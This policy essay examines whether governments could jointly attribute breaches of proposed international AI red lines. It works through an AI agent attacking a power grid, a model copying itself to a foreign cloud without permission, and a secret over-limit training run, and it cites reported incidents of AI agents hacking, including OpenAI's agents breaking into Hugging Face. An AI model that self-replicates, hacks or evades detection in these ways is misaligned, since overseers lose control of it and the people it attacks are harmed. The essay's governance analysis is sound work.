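Governments have talked longest about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that a week of negotiations in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. The forum can act only if every member agrees, according to Mother Jones' *We Like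 War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Any accord that emerges in 2028 may not be binding.

The United States and China have moved faster, though it is hard to tell how far they have got. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

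The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a red line, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

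### Whether any red line binds a state

No worldwide treaty sets a red line specifically for AI. The closest equivalents are regional or voluntary. The EU's AI Act bans some uses inside the EU, such as social scoring, but exempts military ones. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires states that join it to keep AI compatible with human rights, but this duty is so general that an accuser would have little to measure conduct against. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO called for prohibitions on social scoring and mass surveillance in a non-binding recommendation. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and leading AI companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks. Both were political commitments and not legally binding.

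Older treaties bind states whatever technology they use. A government that made a nerve agent with an AI model's help would breach the Chemical Weapons Convention just as it would if its chemists had worked without one. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports a discussion in which some experts preferred, for this reason, to base red lines on weapons covered by existing conventions, because they feared that a new treaty might be weaker.

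For most of the other proposed limits, governments could currently accuse someone only of ignoring a principle or breaking a promise. An accusation might help turn the principle into a rule, but the rule would not apply to what the accused had already done.

### Limits on use, behaviour and development

Campaigners usually sort red lines into two groups. The World Economic Forum article *AI red lines*, co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, separates limits on how people use AI from limits on what a system does, whatever it is asked to do. For example, a ban on AI-based video surveillance restricts the police, whereas a behavioural limit would stop an AI agent from spying through webcams even if doing so would help with a legitimate task.

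A third kind of limit covers what developers may build, and a developer can break it before its system has done anything. The Global Call lists some of these limits among its limits on behaviour, including a ban on developing systems that people could not immediately shut down. CeSIA and its partners want governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable, until developers can do it safely.

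Governments make public attributions after the event. The World Economic Forum's contributors expect governments to enforce limits on how people use AI mainly by punishing violations, but to enforce limits on how AI systems behave partly through design requirements. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. If so, even a prompt and accurate joint accusation would be a poor way to enforce the limits whose violation worries campaigners most.

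The OECD-hosted article also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show in advance that their systems will not cross a line. In the NotPetya case, the accusers had to prove what Russia had done. If a rule required developers to file safety evidence, an accuser would only have to show that a powerful system existed and that its developer had filed nothing. The proposals don't state this, but such a rule would make some accusations much easier to support.

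### An AI-run attack on a power grid

Suppose a military intelligence unit sets an AI agent to break into a neighbouring country's power company, and the agent cuts off electricity to a whole region with little human help. The attack would leave traces on the company's computers, which security companies and allied agencies could examine, as they did after NotPetya. Several governments could check much of the evidence for themselves. If the unit was behind the attack, its state would be legally responsible.

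Proving that AI ran the attack would be harder. If the unit had used a model hosted by an American company, that company would have a record, as Anthropic did of the espionage campaign in 2025. But if the unit had run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, only the unit would have the full record. The victim might notice that the intruder worked very fast and never rested, which would suggest automation but not show how much people had decided.

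Whether an operation breached a red line would depend on the rule's wording. The IDAIS limit covers attacks that a system executes "autonomously". In the campaign Anthropic reported, Claude did most of the hacking but people approved the main steps, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that was autonomous. The Global Call would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, and a military unit could reply that it had kept its agent under control throughout. However, the Call's examples include autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, which would help the accuser if no person had taken part. Bessent's formula is looser still, because an officer who pressed a button would be "involved". The Future Society's experts thought it would always be difficult to tell whether a person had reviewed an AI system's decision or approved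 it without checking.

The accusers might not need the red line, because deliberately blacking out a region is probably unlawful under the rules on sovereignty or intervention, however the attacker did it. They could show that the attack happened, attribute it to the state and cite one of those rules, without determining how much of the attack the AI carried out. A red line would be more useful in this case if it banned AI agents from interfering with other countries' power grids whether or not a person approved each step.

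### A system that copies itself

Suppose a company's model opens an account with a cloud provider in another country and copies itself there without permission. Both the developer and the provider would have logs, and the provider's would show when someone opened the account, how they paid for it and when a very large file arrived. The provider's home government could order it to hand over those records, which would give investigators a second source that the developer did not control. Nobody had such a source for most of what OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

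If the copy never left the company's own data centre, outsiders would have nothing to find. The company might not notice either. OpenAI had full records of its agents' activity and still took weeks to understand what they were doing.

The company would be the responsible party. Its government would be responsible for the copying only if it had instructed the company to do it, had directed or controlled the copying, or had broken a duty of its own to prevent it.

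The OECD-hosted article considers self-replication one of the easier red lines to define, because copying involves identifiable actions. A ban on seeking power would be harder to apply, since a regulator would have to decide whether a system that acquired extra computing capacity for a harmless task had violated the ban. But the proposals define the self-replication red line differently. The World Economic Forum's version says systems must not create copies of themselves, so an accuser would need evidence that copying took place. IDAIS says no system should "be able to" do so, and the Global Call would prohibit systems "capable of" it. Under these two wordings, a company would be in breach even if its model never copied itself, and a laboratory test could prove it. If such a test showed that most leading models had the ability, their developers would all be in breach at once, and governments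 would be choosing which of them to accuse.

The phrase "without approval" could also cause disputes. An engineer who lets an agent manage a company's servers may have authorised copying without intending to. Both IDAIS and the Global Call also combine copying with self-improvement. The Future Society's experts could find no natural threshold for self-improvement, since developers already use AI to improve AI.

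### A secret training run

Developers make a model by training it, which means having thousands of chips adjust it over weeks or months. Governments could limit the total amount of calculation in one training run, which is roughly:

total operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would do 10²⁰ operations per second in total. It would reach a hypothetical limit of 10²⁷ operations after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A developer that stopped on day 110 would comply, while one that continued to day 232 would use twice the limit.

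Outsiders could not easily tell these developers apart. They might learn the size of a data centre from satellite images, chip sales or its electricity supply. But the data centre would look much the same on day 110 as on day 200, and its chips might be used to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model. A developer could also divide the work among several sites. External traces would show that a developer was able to break the limit, but would not establish that it had done so.

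A numerical limit on computing is precise, but governments would still have to agree on what to count. A developer might leave out failed experiments, or the computing another model used to produce training data. The limit could also become ineffective. The Future Society's experts warned that better methods may achieve the same capabilities with much less computing, so a developer could stay under the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent.

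A military laboratory's secret run would be the state's own act, while a company's would raise the same question of responsibility as the self-copying model. In either case, probably only a few intelligence services would have a source inside the organisation. Other governments would have to take their word for it, as Czechia did over the Georgian websites.

| | Attack on a grid | Self-copying model | Secret training run |
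|---|---|---|---|
| Traces outside the developer | Many, on the victim's computers | Some, if the copy reached another company's servers | Few; they show capacity, not use |
| Responsible party | The state | The company | The company, or the state if it ran the project |
| Exactness of the rule | Poor on how autonomous the attack must be | Good for copying, poor for self-improvement | Good, once governments agree what to count |
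| Who could check | Victim, security companies, several governments | Cloud provider and its government | A few intelligence services |

### The case for joint accusation

Governments could use coordinated attribution without first creating a new institution. The Global Call's organisers would like an impartial body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify that AI systems stay within agreed limits. That body would be of little use without the United States and China, and Trump clearly opposes global regulation. Governments that attribute a breach do so in their own names, so no other country can veto their statements, whereas in the Geneva weapons talks a few countries could block what nearly 100 others wanted.

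Coordinated attribution is also fairly quick compared with negotiating a rule. The statement about NotPetya took seven months, which was a long time, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 14 years without agreeing on a rule. An accusation made within months could still be useful if the AI system was running and its developer could be pressed to withdraw it.

Governments also have practice in sharing intelligence with allies, agreeing on a text and publishing it on the same day, and the EU has gone on to impose sanctions. But they have mostly identified culprits and have seldom specified which rule an operation broke. Specifying the rule would be at least as difficult with AI red lines.

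A smaller group of states could try to fix this by adopting its own red lines. The Global Call's organisers cite the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which went ahead without the largest military powers. Members could hold each other to clear rules, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the United States and China stayed out, members could condemn the conduct of most leading developers but could not call it a breach of the treaty by either country.

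### Objections and replies

The governments best able to make accusations also host the leading AI companies. American agencies can get help from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have little reason to publicly accuse these companies of crossing a red line. Chinese agencies are in a similar position with DeepSeek and Alibaba. Officials' public remarks already show a bias toward domestic companies. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the treasury secretary as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He said this four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

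Rivalry between the two governments partly answers this objection, because each has a strong reason to expose the other's companies. Together they might cover most of the leading developers. But neither could see the records of the companies it accused, and neutral countries would struggle to tell well-founded accusations from commercially motivated ones. Other governments can also speak publicly, even about an ally's companies. Australia did so over its Medicare portal, but only after OpenAI had told it about the breach.

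Another objection is that a state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do. Even if the evidence against an AI company were as strong as the evidence against the GRU, it would implicate only the company.

Governments could deal with this when they write the rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to forbid people and companies on their territory from doing what the treaty bans. An AI agreement could likewise oblige each state to license advanced systems, inspect them and punish violations, much as the Global Call's organisers envisage. A state that passed no such law would itself be in breach, and other governments could establish this by reading its laws. Showing that a state had failed to enforce a good law would be harder. Until such an agreement exists, accusers can name the company and leave the rest to national law, as Australia was considering in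 October.

The hardest objection to answer is that some breaches would hurt nobody. NotPetya was visible on thousands of screens, but a model that copied itself and then sat idle, or a banned training run that produced nothing dangerous, would leave no victim to report it, and governments rarely investigate unreported breaches.

Governments have sometimes jointly established breaches in arms control. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers backed an American finding that Russia had broken a 1987 treaty by developing a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Nobody had been hurt, and Russia denied the breach. The ministers' statement named the treaty, which specified the banned ranges in kilometres, so it was closer to a finding of breach than anything the same governments had published about NotPetya ten months earlier. But other countries can watch a missile's test flights. Much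 less can be seen of software from outside, so governments would depend on employees who came forward, on auditors or on the developers' own reports. They could use such information to make a joint accusation, but the accusation would not be a substitute for it.

Governments may also be unwilling to allow outside inspection. The Future Society's experts expected companies to cite trade secrecy, and expected both companies and governments to use national security to justify superficial human oversight. A government that used those arguments to protect its own developers would struggle to object if China did the same.

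### What would make an accusation stronger

Some existing proposals would help. The Future Society's experts suggested that companies renting out computing power should log large AI workloads, which would provide records held outside the developer for both the self-copying model and the secret training run. They also wanted developers to make tamper-proof commitments. In a simple version, a developer would use a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint of its training records and publish it immediately. If investigators later obtained the records, they could recompute the fingerprint, which would not match if anyone had altered them. This cannot show that the original records were complete or accurate.

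CeSIA and its partners proposed letting auditors decide the scope of an investigation and publish the results. If that had applied to the Hugging Face inquiry, the outside team could have examined how OpenAI trained the models and what the agents did after 13 July. CeSIA and its partners also wanted companies to report serious incidents quickly and publicly, which would help most when an incident has no outside victim.

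Other possible measures are inferred from the cyber cases. Governments could agree in advance on what evidence a joint accusation about AI should include, such as log extracts, their sources and the results of any attempts to reproduce the behaviour. If each signatory also disclosed whether it had its own evidence, readers would not mistake an accusation based on one company's logs for the independent findings of several governments.

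The accused could have a fixed period to reply before publication. A chance to reply would matter more for AI than it did for NotPetya, because an accused developer often holds the records that could clear it. Outsiders could reasonably take a refusal to produce those records into account, though it would not prove guilt. Washington and Beijing could raise such questions privately through their new channel, if they were willing to use it for more than emergencies.

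Finally, the statement should name the rule that was broken and say whether it is a treaty obligation, a voluntary norm or a company's own promise. For the grid attack, the rule might be sovereignty, and for a training run it might be a numerical limit, stated along with how far the developer had exceeded it. Allies who disagreed about the law could each name a different rule. Governments that could not name one would have to admit that they were only expressing disapproval. Most of the governments that accused Russia in February 2018 would have been in that position.
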